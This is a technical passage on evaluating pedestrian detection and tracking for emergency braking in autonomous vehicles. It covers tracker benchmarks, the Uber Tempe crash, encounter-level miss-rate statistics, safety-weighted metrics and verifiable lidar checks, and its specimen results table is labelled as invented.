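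Other trackers replace the constant-velocity assumption. An interacting multiple-model filter runs several motion models at once, such as constant velocity, constant acceleration and constant turn rate. After each detection, it gives more weight to the models that predicted the position best. *Towards Accurate State Estimation* (Nagy, Werghi and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model and scales its velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) according to how much the object has recently moved. For a car waiting behind a bus, the velocity term shrinks towards zero and the predicted box stays in place. Its filter processed 1.72 times as many frames per second as the multiple-model filter.

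*IMM-based Multiple Object Tracking using a State Prediction Neural Network* (Lim, Paek and Kong, 2026) adds a learned predictor to the multiple-model filter. A small transformer predicts an object's next movement from up to five earlier radar measurements, and the filter weighs that prediction against those of the three motion models.

Most tracker comparisons include two scores, HOTA and IDF1. Both run from 0 to 100 per cent and are higher when a tracker keeps the same identity on the same object.

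| Tracker or filter | Compared with | Data | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-SORT | SORT | DanceTrack (dancers) | HOTA | 47.9 | 54.6 |
| OA-SORT | Hybrid-SORT | DanceTrack | HOTA | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| OA-SORT | Hybrid-SORT | MOT17 (pedestrians) | HOTA | 63.6 | 64.2 |
| Multiple-model filter | Constant-jerk filter | KITTI, 20-frame gaps | HOTA | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| Adaptive filter (Nagy) | Constant-jerk filter | KITTI, 20-frame gaps | HOTA | 81.7 | 83.8 |
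| Multiple-model filter with learned predictor | Multiple-model filter | RadarScenes | IDF1 | 82.3 | 90.2 |

OC-SORT's large gain was on footage of dancers, who look alike, cross often and change direction abruptly. On MOT17, where people mostly walk in straight lines, it scored 63.2, while ByteTrack, an earlier tracker, scored 63.1 with the same detections. OC-SORT also repairs a track only after the detector finds the person again, so it does not improve the forecast while the person is undetected.

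OA-SORT improved four other trackers on DanceTrack by an average of 2.1 HOTA points. However, Li, Ma and colleagues report that it does worse than the original tracker when something hides the lower part of the body, because the bottom edge of the box no longer shows who is in front. Parked cars hide the same part of the body. The method also increases tracking time from about 10 to 25 milliseconds per frame, which is a tenth of a 0.25-second deadline.

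For the gap test, Nagy and colleagues removed detections only from objects that appeared in at least 35 frames, or 3.5 seconds of KITTI video, so the result doesn't cover people who have just come into view. Their baseline assumes constant jerk, so the test doesn't show how much either filter would gain over SORT's simpler model. On Waymo's street recordings, the baseline was slightly more accurate than both alternatives within 30 m, the range that matters most for braking in town. On a drive through Munich with 56,997 detections, the average prediction error was 13.3 cm for the baseline, 13.0 cm for the multiple-model filter and 12.8 cm for the adaptive one.

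The adaptive filter could also react late to a sudden start. To keep forecasts steady for stationary objects such as parked cars, it scales the velocity by the spread of the object's last 23 positions and applies the full velocity only once that spread reaches 14 cm. If a child stands at the kerb for 23 frames, at 10 frames a second, and then runs off it at 2.2 m/s, the forecast will briefly underestimate the child's movement. Ignoring measurement noise, the formula gives the velocity about a third of its proper weight after the first frame of movement and 70 per cent after the second.

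The radar tracker's results show how much these methods still depend on detection. When Lim and colleagues randomly removed 10 per cent of the measurements, the tracker's IDF1 fell from 90.2 to 76.1 per cent. With 20 per cent removed, it fell to 58.5 per cent. They used the dataset's labels to group radar points into objects, so the test included no detector errors other than the missing measurements.

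### What tracking scores leave out

Adžemović gives the definitions of the usual scores. The oldest, MOTA, counts errors:

MOTA = 1 − (false positives + misses + identity switches)/labelled boxes

IDF1 pairs each real object with one track for the whole video. Boxes on which the pair agree are identity true positives (IDTP). Labelled boxes left over are identity false negatives (IDFN), and leftover boxes from the tracker are identity false positives (IDFP):

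IDF1 = IDTP/(IDTP + ½·IDFN + ½·IDFP)

HOTA combines detection and association:

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false positives. AssA measures how much each object's path overlaps with its matched track, averaged over all correct detections. The published HOTA score is an average over 19 IoU thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

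None of these formulas includes the time at which an error occurs. Suppose a person is visible for 300 frames, or 10 seconds, and the tracker's boxes fit perfectly except for one error:

| Error | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA | Effect on the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first 6 frames are missing | 98% | 99% | 98% | 0.2 seconds late |
| The last 6 frames are missing | 98% | 99% | 98% | None |
| The track gets a new identity halfway, after the alert | 99.7% | 50% | 71% | None |

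The late alert would use up most of the 0.25 seconds allowed by the specimen requirement. Yet the tracker that produced it scores as well as one that made a harmless error, and far better on IDF1 and HOTA than one that alerted on time. A benchmark also averages over every object in the video, including people who never come near the car's path.

Some published scores include boxes that were added too late for an alert. Cao and colleagues found that waiting to confirm new tracks noticeably lowered OC-SORT's results on KITTI, so they also report a version that adds the missing early boxes after tracking finishes. This raised HOTA from 53.0 to 54.7 for pedestrians and from 74.6 to 76.5 for cars. Using later frames to fill gaps afterwards also raised the DanceTrack score from 54.6 to 55.1. A buyer should ask for the delay between a person becoming visible and the tracker reporting a usable velocity.

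### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. She was not hidden or moving fast. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash shows that the tracking software was badly designed:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
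|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (laser scanner) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown | Switched between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

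The software predicted each object's path from its class and its earlier positions, but ignored the earlier positions whenever the class changed. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. The woman was crossing the lanes, which neither assumption allowed for. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved about 5 m between the laser scanner's first detection and the last row of the table, so her earlier positions would have clearly shown her direction.

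The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's final report. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing needless hard braking. If moderate braking could not prevent a collision after the delay, the software would only warn the operator and slow the car gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the impact speed. According to *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the warning came one second after the software recognised the danger, which left the operator about 0.2 seconds. The operator had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

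The earlier prediction errors mattered more than that one-second delay. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph (72 km/h) needs about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. A correct forecast in the roughly 3.5 seconds between the first detection and that point could have prevented the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

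A change of class can still break a track in newer trackers. The tracker that Lim and colleagues published in September 2026 matches measurements only to tracks of the same class. Their test took the classes from the dataset's labels, so it could not show what happens when a detector changes the class it assigns to a person pushing a bicycle. An engineer can test for this fault by changing an object's class halfway through a recorded track and checking whether the tracker keeps the object's velocity.

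## Measuring how often the system fails

A low confidence score, an outdated frame or a broken track can each cause an alert to come too late or not at all. A test of the whole system counts the encounters in which this happens. An encounter is one complete meeting between the system and one potential hazard, and it counts as one trial regardless of how many frames it lasts.

### Running the test

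The tester first decides when an encounter begins and ends. Under the specimen requirement, it begins when the person's occlusion level first falls to 50 per cent. It ends when the person leaves the car's path, the car stops or the two collide.

A run succeeds if the car meets the 0.25-second deadline for full braking. Full braking at 0.26 seconds counts as a miss even if the car stops before reaching the person, because the next person may be closer. If the car was already braking for a litter bin when the person appeared, the tester records a false alarm and repeats the run.

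The tester then groups the encounters by occlusion level, speed, distance and light, the conditions most likely to change the miss rate. Occlusion is always 50 per cent when the clock starts, so the tester records its level at the deadline. A running child is in full view by then, while someone edging out slowly may still be partly hidden. The tester must fix the groups before anyone sees the results, because otherwise the boundaries could be chosen to spread the failures thinly across groups.

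Each group also needs an exact definition. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety argument for a simulated emergency brake that uses a YOLOv5 detector. It divides the test images into eight groups, including near, far, walking, running and "occluded". The occluded group contains only people whose bounding box touches the edge of the image, so a good result there would be weak evidence that the system can detect people behind parked cars.

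After the trials, the tester reports the number of encounters, the number of misses and a range for the true miss rate in each group.

### From missed frames to missed encounters

Detector tests usually count errors frame by frame, but one missed frame rarely causes a collision. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how many missed frames would make a collision unavoidable when a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Their detector used a laser scanner at 10 frames a second. The tracker lost a vehicle after nine consecutive missed frames, and braking then had to stop for another five frames, about half a second, before a collision became unavoidable. The detector therefore had to miss at least 14 frames.

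It missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded ones. To allow for chance, Salay and colleagues used the upper ends of 99 per cent confidence intervals, 6.7 and 11.0 per cent. An approach lasts at most 55 frames, so if frames are independent, the chance of at least 14 misses is:

P = Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

Here p is the miss rate per frame, and C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. The result is 0.001 per cent for ordinary scenes and 0.2 per cent for crowded ones. Crowded scenes made up only 3.5 per cent of the frames but contributed almost 90 per cent of the calculated risk, mainly because their miss rate was estimated from just 67 frames and is very uncertain.

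Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses are not independent from frame to frame for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If the detector always missed the same 6.7 per cent of vehicles, the chance of a dangerous gap would be 6.7 per cent, thousands of times the calculated figure. Counting failures over whole encounters avoids assuming independence.

### What averages hide

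Suppose a system misses 5 per cent of 10,000 encounters with people. The person is easy to see in 9,500 of them, and the system misses 2.9 per cent of those, or about 275. The person is largely hidden in the other 500, and the system misses 45 per cent of those, or 225. Halving the miss rate for the easy encounters would lower the overall rate to 3.6 per cent, but the system would still miss just as many hidden people. On a street where 30 per cent of encounters involve largely hidden people, the original system would miss 15.5 per cent of all encounters.

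Average precision (AP) has the same weakness, and it also counts each frame separately. If an adult is in view for 60 frames and the detector finds them in 57, while a child is in view for 6 frames and the detector finds them in none, recall is 86 per cent by frame but 50 per cent by encounter. AP also summarises performance across all confidence thresholds, although a product runs at only one. Streaming accuracy accounts for delay but averages over objects in the same way.

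The log-average miss rate can also be distorted by one very low value, because it is a geometric mean. A detector that misses 20 per cent of people at eight of the nine permitted levels of false positives, and 0.2 per cent at the loosest, scores 12 per cent. Yet the loosest setting may produce too many false alarms for the operator ever to use it.

Feifel and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in their 44 detectors. One design had the worst average score on the usual "reasonable" subset, 11.6 per cent, but it included the detector with the fewest ghost boxes at the threshold that minimised misses nearby. The design with the second-best usual score came last on clearly visible people nearby when the researchers counted only ghosts as false positives.

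### Eight kinds of error

Feifel and colleagues sorted errors into eight categories to show such differences. They used CityPersons images in which annotators had marked the pixels belonging to each person and object.

| Error | Definition | Labelled people |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground miss | Clearly visible and at least 190 pixels tall, which means within about 22 m | 348 |
| Background miss | Clearly visible but smaller | 1,269 |
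| Environmental occlusion miss | Hidden by things such as cars, signs or plants, or cut off by the image edge | 364 |
| Crowd occlusion miss | Hidden by other people | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion miss | Hidden by both | 130 |
| Scale error | A false positive centred on a person but the wrong size | – |
| Localisation error | Another false positive whose IoU with a labelled box is at least 0.25 | – |
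| Ghost detection | Any other false positive | – |

For each of the first five categories, the miss rate is the number of people missed divided by the number labelled. The false-positive categories help distinguish a badly placed box on a real pedestrian from a box on an empty road, which is more likely to cause needless braking.

The categories only partly suit the specimen requirement. A half-hidden child 5 m away and one 60 m away fall into the same category, and the main results cover only the two visible categories. The printed formulas also contain a mistake. They class a person as hidden by the environment if other objects fill more than 70 per cent of the box, but then move everyone above 52.5 per cent into the ambiguous category. Read literally, the formulas leave nobody in the environmental category, although the paper counts 364 people there. Anyone reusing the method should check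 the published code.

The 2025 paper is a repost of one that Feifel and colleagues presented at the AISafety workshop in Vienna in July 2022. The two versions have the same title, authors, abstract and main results, so they count as a single piece of evidence.

### Weighting objects by danger

Another approach gives more weight to the objects a car is most likely to hit. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, calculate three weights between 0 and 1 for each object:

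κd = max(0, 1 − d²/Dmax²)

κr = max(0, 1 − r²/Rmax²)

κt = max(0, 1 − t²/Tmax²)

Here d is the object's distance from the car, r is how close it will pass if both keep their present velocity, and t is the time until then. Beyond the limits Dmax, Rmax and Tmax, which the tester chooses, the weights are zero. If the object is moving away, κr and κt are also zero. The combined weight is:

κ = 1 − (1 − κd)(1 − κr)(1 − κt)

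Two scores then replace recall and precision:

safety-weighted recall = Σκ′(found) / [Σκ(found) + Σκ(missed)]

reliability-weighted precision = Σκ(found) / [Σκ′(found) + Σκ′(false positives)]

The weight κ comes from the labels and κ′ from the detector's estimates of position and velocity. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

With limits of 30 m, 20 m and 8 seconds, a cyclist 20 m away who will pass within 2 m of the car in 2 seconds has a weight of almost 1.00. A second car, 28 m away and moving away, has a weight of 0.13. If the detector finds only one of the two and estimates its motion correctly, ordinary recall is 0.5 whichever one it finds. Safety-weighted recall is 0.89 if it finds the cyclist and 0.11 if it finds the second car.

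Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The weighted ranking differed from the ordinary AP ranking in 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within 0.5 m of the real car, and in 1,425 when it could be up to 4 m away. A supplier could therefore search for limits that favour its own detector, so the buyer should set them in advance.

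The weights also need checking against the intended use. With the limits above, a parked car that the vehicle will pass at 3 m has a κr of 0.98, so missing it lowers the score nearly as much as missing someone who steps into the road. An object on a direct collision course has a weight of 1 even if the collision is a minute away. The numerator of the recall formula also uses the detector's own estimates, so placing the departing car almost 4 m too close would raise the score from 0.11 to 0.32 while the cyclist remained undetected.

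Calculating recall separately for each level of risk is simpler. Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Ranked Recall*, use three levels:

- The risk is imminent if the car and the object will collide at their present velocities before the car can stop.
- It is potential if they could collide in that time should either one speed up, brake or turn.
- All other objects form the third level.

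For the second level, each possible position lies within a circle of radius ½·a·t² around the predicted one, where the acceleration a is set at 7.5 m/s². At 30 km/h and with 0.1 seconds of processing, the method's formula gives a stopping time t of 1.3 seconds, so each circle has a radius of 6.4 m. Few people could run that far in that time from a standing start, so the method tends to include too many objects rather than too few.

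A detection counts if it covers at least 80 per cent of the labelled box, so one large box around two people counts for both. This rule suits automatic braking, which requires detecting only that something is there. However, a detector that drew a box around the whole image would score perfectly, so the tester must also report false alarms.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For a stationary object in the car's path, their equations reduce to:

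a = v²/(2(R − v·t))

Here v is the car's speed, R is the distance to the object, and t is the reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. A car travelling at 30 km/h must brake at 4.6 m/s² if it first detects a pedestrian at 10 m, and at 7.7 m/s² if it first detects the pedestrian at 7 m. The score for a missed object is the highest required braking during the time the detector misses it. The score for a false positive is the average required braking multiplied by how long the false detection lasts.

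Kaul and colleagues found that between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The count of remaining errors still overstates the danger, because the method ignores lanes and about nine in ten of the critical misses for cars on nuScenes lay outside the vehicle's path. Their 2 m matching limit also affects the count, since a box 2.1 m from the real object is treated as a miss even though a car might respond to it correctly. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find failures worth investigating and warn against using them to certify safety.

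Another measure, from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025, first appeared in 2020), accounts for how long detection took. In that paper's results, the safety score was 0.58 at a recall of 0.35 but 0.47 at a recall of 0.50. *EPSM* (2025) includes the severity of a collision with each type of object. The important test of any such score is whether it predicts collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares its measure with the collision rate in a simulation where the car reacts to what the detector reports. Without a similar comparison, a weighted score can help choose which detector to test further, but it cannot replace the miss rate per encounter.

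### How many encounters are enough

A system that misses nothing in 100 encounters may still have a miss rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no miss in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper limit, about 3/n. To support a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss. The example requirement of 1 in 100 needs only about 300, but each combination of conditions needs its own 300. With two levels for each of the four conditions, there are 16 combinations, which need 4,800 encounters in total.

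Each miss raises the number needed:

| Misses observed | 95% upper limit | Encounters for 1 in 100 | Encounters for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 10,500 |
| 12 | 19.4/n | 1,950 | 19,500 |

A good system is most likely to fail the smallest test, which has 300 encounters and allows no misses. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing it. If the tester plans 1,950 encounters and allows 12 misses, the same system has about an 80 per cent chance. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) uses this approach to plan sample sizes, requiring at least an 80 per cent chance of passing. The tester must choose the number of encounters in advance, because adding more until the result looks good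 makes the limit invalid.

The method of calculation also matters when there are few misses. Salay and colleagues used an approximation that works poorly for rare events. Their crowded frames contained three misses out of 67. The approximation puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 11 per cent, but an exact calculation puts it at about 15 per cent.

The same rule applies to false alarms. Showing that the system meets the example limit of one false alarm in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without one. The earlier fleet of 1,000 vehicles would collect those hours in three days, with the system running but unable to brake.

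Some reliability targets are too strict to verify by testing alone. In a highway example, *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) concludes that severe misses must be rarer than 1 in 10,000 for the car to match human drivers on severe accidents. Showing this would take 30,000 independent trials without a severe miss. For a stricter target, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) calculates that testing two detection systems with almost unrelated errors would take at least 37 billion frames, or 39 years of video at 30 frames a second.

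### Why frames are not trials

As in the tracker examples, the results from successive frames are not independent. If clips of m frames contain N frames in total, the number of independent frames that would carry the same information is:

effective number = N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames in the same clip, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With 3,000 frames in clips of 30 and a correlation of 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.8 = 24.2, so the frames provide about as much information as 124 independent ones. If the detector missed nobody, the upper limit on its miss rate is 2.4 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for 3,000 independent frames.

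A test with no misses can't be used to estimate the correlation, so the safe choice is to treat the 100 clips as 100 trials. This gives an upper limit of 3 per cent on the miss rate.

Encounters can also be correlated if they share a location, a dummy or the weather. Suppose a team makes 30 runs at each of ten sites, and the correlation within a site is only 0.1. The 300 runs then give about as much information as 77 independent runs, enough to support a claim that the miss rate is no higher than 3.9 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. Adding sites would help more than adding runs at the same sites.

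### Where the encounters come from

No single source provides both realistic hazards and enough of them.

| Source | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | False-alarm rate; miss rate in common situations | Miss rate in rare hazards; effect of the car's own response |
| Test track | Time from visibility to braking, with the real camera and brakes | Performance across the full variety of people, clothes and streets |
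| Simulation | Search for dangerous combinations of speed, angle and distance | Real miss rate, until track tests confirm it |
| Superimposed occlusion | Change in detection as more of the same person is hidden | Timing; effect of natural shadows and edges |
| Fault injection | Response to a known fault, such as a lost frame | How often the fault occurs |

Recorded driving contains few hazards. Among 27,973 objects in 24 Waymo recordings, Bansal and colleagues found 952 with a potential collision risk and none with an imminent risk. At the rate given earlier of one hazard in 1,000 hours, recording 300 hazards would take 300,000 hours of driving.

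On a test track, a team can move a dummy out from behind a parked car and measure its position throughout, as official test programmes do. At ten minutes per run, 300 runs take 50 hours. Many identical runs with one dummy mainly show how the system responds to that dummy.

Simulation offers more variety. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight human figures at four speeds, crossing from either side at seven angles and ten starting distances, or walking along the road. Every figure moved in a straight line at constant speed, so none started suddenly, and the recording car stood still. Before relying on simulated miss rates, a team should stage some of the same encounters on a track and check that the system fails in the same ones.

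In superimposed occlusion, the team pastes a picture of a car or sign over a person in a recorded image. Because the person stays the same, any change in the result comes from the pasted object. Five versions of one image are not five independent trials, because they all show the same person. The pasted edge may also look unnatural enough to help or hinder the detector.

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose. The tester might delete the first three detections of a person, delay a frame by 50 milliseconds or cover part of the lens, and then check whether the alert still meets its deadline. To turn the result into a failure rate, the tester needs field data on how often each fault happens.

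### Missing labels

Annotators also overlook partly hidden people, often the same ones the detector misses. Suppose a set of images contains 1,000 partly hidden people and annotators label 900. The detector finds 720 of those 900, so its measured miss rate is 20 per cent. If it finds only 30 of the 100 unlabelled people, its true miss rate is 25 per cent, and the 30 correct detections count as false positives.

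If the system may fail at most 1 time in 100, a few missing labels can change whether it passes. A second annotator can check the images against earlier and later frames in which the person is easier to see. Track tests and simulation avoid most of the problem because the team already knows where each person is.

### Tuning on the test data

A team will overestimate how well its system performs if it chooses the confidence threshold on its test data, or if it tests many versions and reports the best. Suppose 20 versions each have a true miss rate of 2 per cent, and the team tests them all on the same 100 encounters. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one version will miss nobody. Related errors make this less likely, but the best result still overstates how reliable the system is.

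Feifel and colleagues used the same images to choose each detector's version and threshold and to measure its performance. A detector that found all 348 foreground pedestrians could therefore have a true miss rate above 0.9 per cent, the upper limit calculated for no misses in 348 independent trials.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* used separate data for training, threshold setting and testing. The developers set the threshold at 0.448 on 27,843 images reserved for this purpose, aiming for one false positive per 1,000 images. They kept frames from the same video together when dividing the development data between training and threshold setting. Engineers from another company then tested the detector on human figures that the developers had never used.

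### After a software update

Updating the detector can change which people it misses, so the old miss rate no longer applies. Salay and colleagues designed their calculation so that retraining the detector requires recalculating only its frame-level miss rates, while the hazards and test images stay the same. A new tracker would also change how many missed frames lead to a collision.

Repeating the old encounters with the new version is a useful first check. The tester should compare the two versions encounter by encounter, because the totals can match even when the failures differ. If each version misses a person in 3 out of 300 encounters, but not in the same encounters, the miss rate is unchanged even though the update has introduced three new failures.

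Old encounters become less reliable as evidence each time developers use them to choose between versions. A new claim about the miss rate therefore needs some encounters the developers have not seen. If the camera, exposure or processor has changed, old recordings are not enough, and the team must also repeat the track tests.

### A specimen results table

The results below are invented and cover six of the 16 groups for one software version, on a dry road, with the threshold fixed before the test. The range runs from the lower to the upper 95 per cent limit, assuming independent encounters. A group meets the example requirement if the upper limit is at most 1 per cent and fails if the lower limit is above 1 per cent. Otherwise it needs more encounters.

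The system would pass if the six groups were combined, even though it missed 6 per cent of the encounters in the hardest group. Based on these results, the operator should keep the vehicle at or below 14 km/h at night near places where someone could be hidden.

| Light | Car's speed | Distance at start | Hidden at deadline | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate (range) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
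| Day | 5–14 km/h | Under 4 m | Under 10% | 600 | 0 | 0% (0–0.5%) | Meets |
| Day | 14–20 km/h | 4–10 m | Under 10% | 600 | 1 | 0.2% (0.01–0.8%) | Meets |
| Day | 14–20 km/h | Under 4 m | 10–50% | 320 | 2 | 0.6% (0.1–2.0%) | Needs more |
| Night | 5–14 km/h | Under 4 m | Under 10% | 480 | 1 | 0.2% (0.01–0.99%) | Meets |
| Night | 14–20 km/h | 4–10 m | Under 10% | 320 | 3 | 0.9% (0.3–2.4%) | Needs more |
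| Night | 14–20 km/h | Under 4 m | 10–50% | 150 | 9 | 6.0% (3.1–10.5%) | Fails |
| All six groups | | | | 2,470 | 16 | 0.6% (0.4–0.98%) | Hides the failure |

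## Adding a check that is not learned

In the specimen results above, the system missed 6 per cent of the encounters in its hardest group. A non-learned check running alongside the detector might catch some of these. Because the check applies fixed rules to measured distances, an engineer can work out in advance which obstacles it will always detect and under what conditions, which a second neural network would not allow.

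A check that is not learned can detect only that something solid is in the path, which is often enough for emergency braking. It cannot distinguish a child from a litter bin or predict that a person is about to turn.

### Sensors for a geometric check

| Sensor | Fixed rule | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance in many directions) | Group the points that rise above the road | Fog, spray, and very dark or transparent surfaces |
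| Radar | Look for a return whose distance and speed imply a collision | Poor at separating a person from a parked car; someone crossing sideways can resemble a stationary object |
| Stereo cameras | Find the same detail in two images and calculate its distance | Darkness, glare and blank surfaces |
| Light curtain | Stop the machine if anything interrupts a row of beams | Covers only a fixed opening |
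| Laser scanner on a machine | Stop if anything enters a preset zone | Usually measures one flat plane, so it misses a person's body leaning in above it |

The safe distance for a light curtain or scanner is simple to calculate. If a person walks at 1.6 m/s and the machine takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the beam must be at least 0.8 m from the danger, plus an allowance for an outstretched arm.

Vehicles need a longer range. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, chose lidar partly because its error grows in proportion to distance, while a stereo pair's error grows with the square of distance. With two cameras 0.3 m apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a matching error of a quarter of a pixel changes the measured distance by 8 cm at 10 m and by 75 cm at 30 m. Some stereo systems also match the images with a neural network, which makes the check learned.

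### Avoiding an obstacle without naming it

Perception Simplex runs a lidar check alongside a car's ordinary driving software and brakes if the software has missed an obstacle. Its name comes from Simplex, an older design that pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple one whose behaviour engineers can prove. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes the design, and *Perception simplex* (2024) is the journal version.

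The design rests on the argument that a car can avoid an obstacle without classifying it. Suppose obstacles occupy the areas O₁, O₂ and so on. Let outside(O) equal 1 if the car is outside area O and 0 if it is inside. Then:

outside(O₁) × outside(O₂) × … = outside(O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ …)

The left side is calculated from each obstacle separately, while the right side uses only the total occupied area. Both equal 1 in the same situations, so the car can plan a collision-free path without knowing what the obstacles are or where one ends and the next begins.

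This is enough for obstacles whose positions are known, but a child, unlike a bollard, may move within the next second. Bansal and colleagues accept that classification helps predict movement, but their check instead allows for movement in any direction up to a maximum acceleration, much as *Risk Ranked Recall* does.

The check therefore needs each obstacle's distance and the stretch of road it blocks. Underestimating the distance causes needless braking, while overestimating it can cause a collision, so the design strictly limits only overestimates.

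### The detectability condition

The lidar in this design has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a fixed angle, and measures a column of points at every small step as it turns. A program called Depth Clustering starts at the lowest point in each column, which it treats as road, and works upward, calculating the slope from each point to the next. On flat road the slope stays near zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the program marks the upper point and everything above it in that column as an obstacle.

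Suppose the lidar is 2.18 m above the road and three neighbouring beams point 6.0, 5.7 and 5.4 degrees below horizontal. A box stands 21 m away. The first beam meets the road at 20.8 m, just in front of the box. The second hits the box 9 cm above the road, and the third hits it at 20 cm. Between the first two points, the height rises 9 cm over 22 cm, a slope of about 22 degrees, so the program detects the box.

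Two returns from a vertical surface are always enough to exceed the 10-degree limit on slope change. If the slope up to the first return is α, the first change is α and the second is 90° − α, because the slope between the two returns is 90 degrees. One of these changes must be at least 45 degrees. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the same two-return rule to an air taxi.

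Beams spread out with distance. At a spacing of 0.3 degrees, neighbouring beams are 11 cm apart at 21 m and 39 cm apart at 75 m, so a distant obstacle must be taller to catch two of them. The exact minimum height rises and falls as beams pass over the top of the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line that never lies below it, which gives the detectability condition:

height ≥ a × distance + b

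Here a and b depend on the beam angles, the height of the lidar and the program's settings. Any obstacle that satisfies the condition is certain to be detected, provided these constraints hold:

- Each beam returns a measurable signal from the first solid thing it meets. Smoke, dust, fog and rain can prevent this, as can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle is wide enough. Its width must be at least π × distance × step angle/180, where the step angle is how far the lidar turns between columns, in degrees.
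- At least one beam meets the road in front of the obstacle.

The surface must also slope by more than the 10-degree limit, or the program will treat it as road. Other versions of the proof allow for sloping ground, a gap beneath the obstacle and small errors in measured distance.

The width constraint matters for people who are partly hidden. The lidar on Waymo's recording cars has a step of 0.136 degrees, so an object 18 cm wide satisfies the constraint at the full range of 75 m. The simulated lidar in the later tests has a step of 1 degree, so an object 21 m away must be 37 cm wide. If half of a child 0.4 m wide is visible, that lidar is certain to return a point from the child only within about 11 m.

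The third constraint excludes some of the most urgent cases. The lowest beam of Waymo's roof lidar meets the road 6.7 m away. In the specimen requirement, a car at 20 km/h is 3.25 m from the meeting point when the child becomes half visible. If the lidar sits 2 m behind the front bumper, it is only about 5.3 m from the child, so the guarantee does not apply. Bansal and colleagues suggest adding low-mounted lidars to detect nearby obstacles.

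### The safe speed, worked through

The car must be able to stop within the distance D at which detection is certain. Solving the earlier stopping-distance formula for speed, with a delay L and a deceleration B, gives:

v = √((B·L)² + 2·B·D) − B·L

The printed formula puts the last term under the square root, but the derivation shows that it belongs outside. The difference is negligible at short delays.

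Bansal and colleagues calculate a safe speed for a car approaching the back of a saloon car, which they take to be 0.75 m high. They assume that the approaching car brakes at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.01 seconds, and they add a safety margin of 0.1 m. The safe speed is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. At that speed the car travels 0.2 m before braking and 20.9 m while braking, so with the margin its lidar must be guaranteed to detect the other car from about 21 m.

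Assuming a delay of 0.01 seconds is too optimistic for a real car. In the same work, the slowest measured times were 38 milliseconds for obstacle detection and 10 milliseconds for deciding whether to brake, or 48 milliseconds in total. A lidar that turns ten times a second can add 100 milliseconds, and the brakes might need another 200 milliseconds to build up force. The table shows the effect of these delays and of poorer conditions.

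| Conditions | Safe speed |
|---|---|
| Parameters from the example | 64 km/h |
| Delay of 0.048 s | 63 km/h |
| Delay of 0.35 s | 55 km/h |
| Delay of 0.35 s, wet road (6 m/s²) | 50 km/h |
| Delay of 0.35 s, dry road, haze | 35 km/h |

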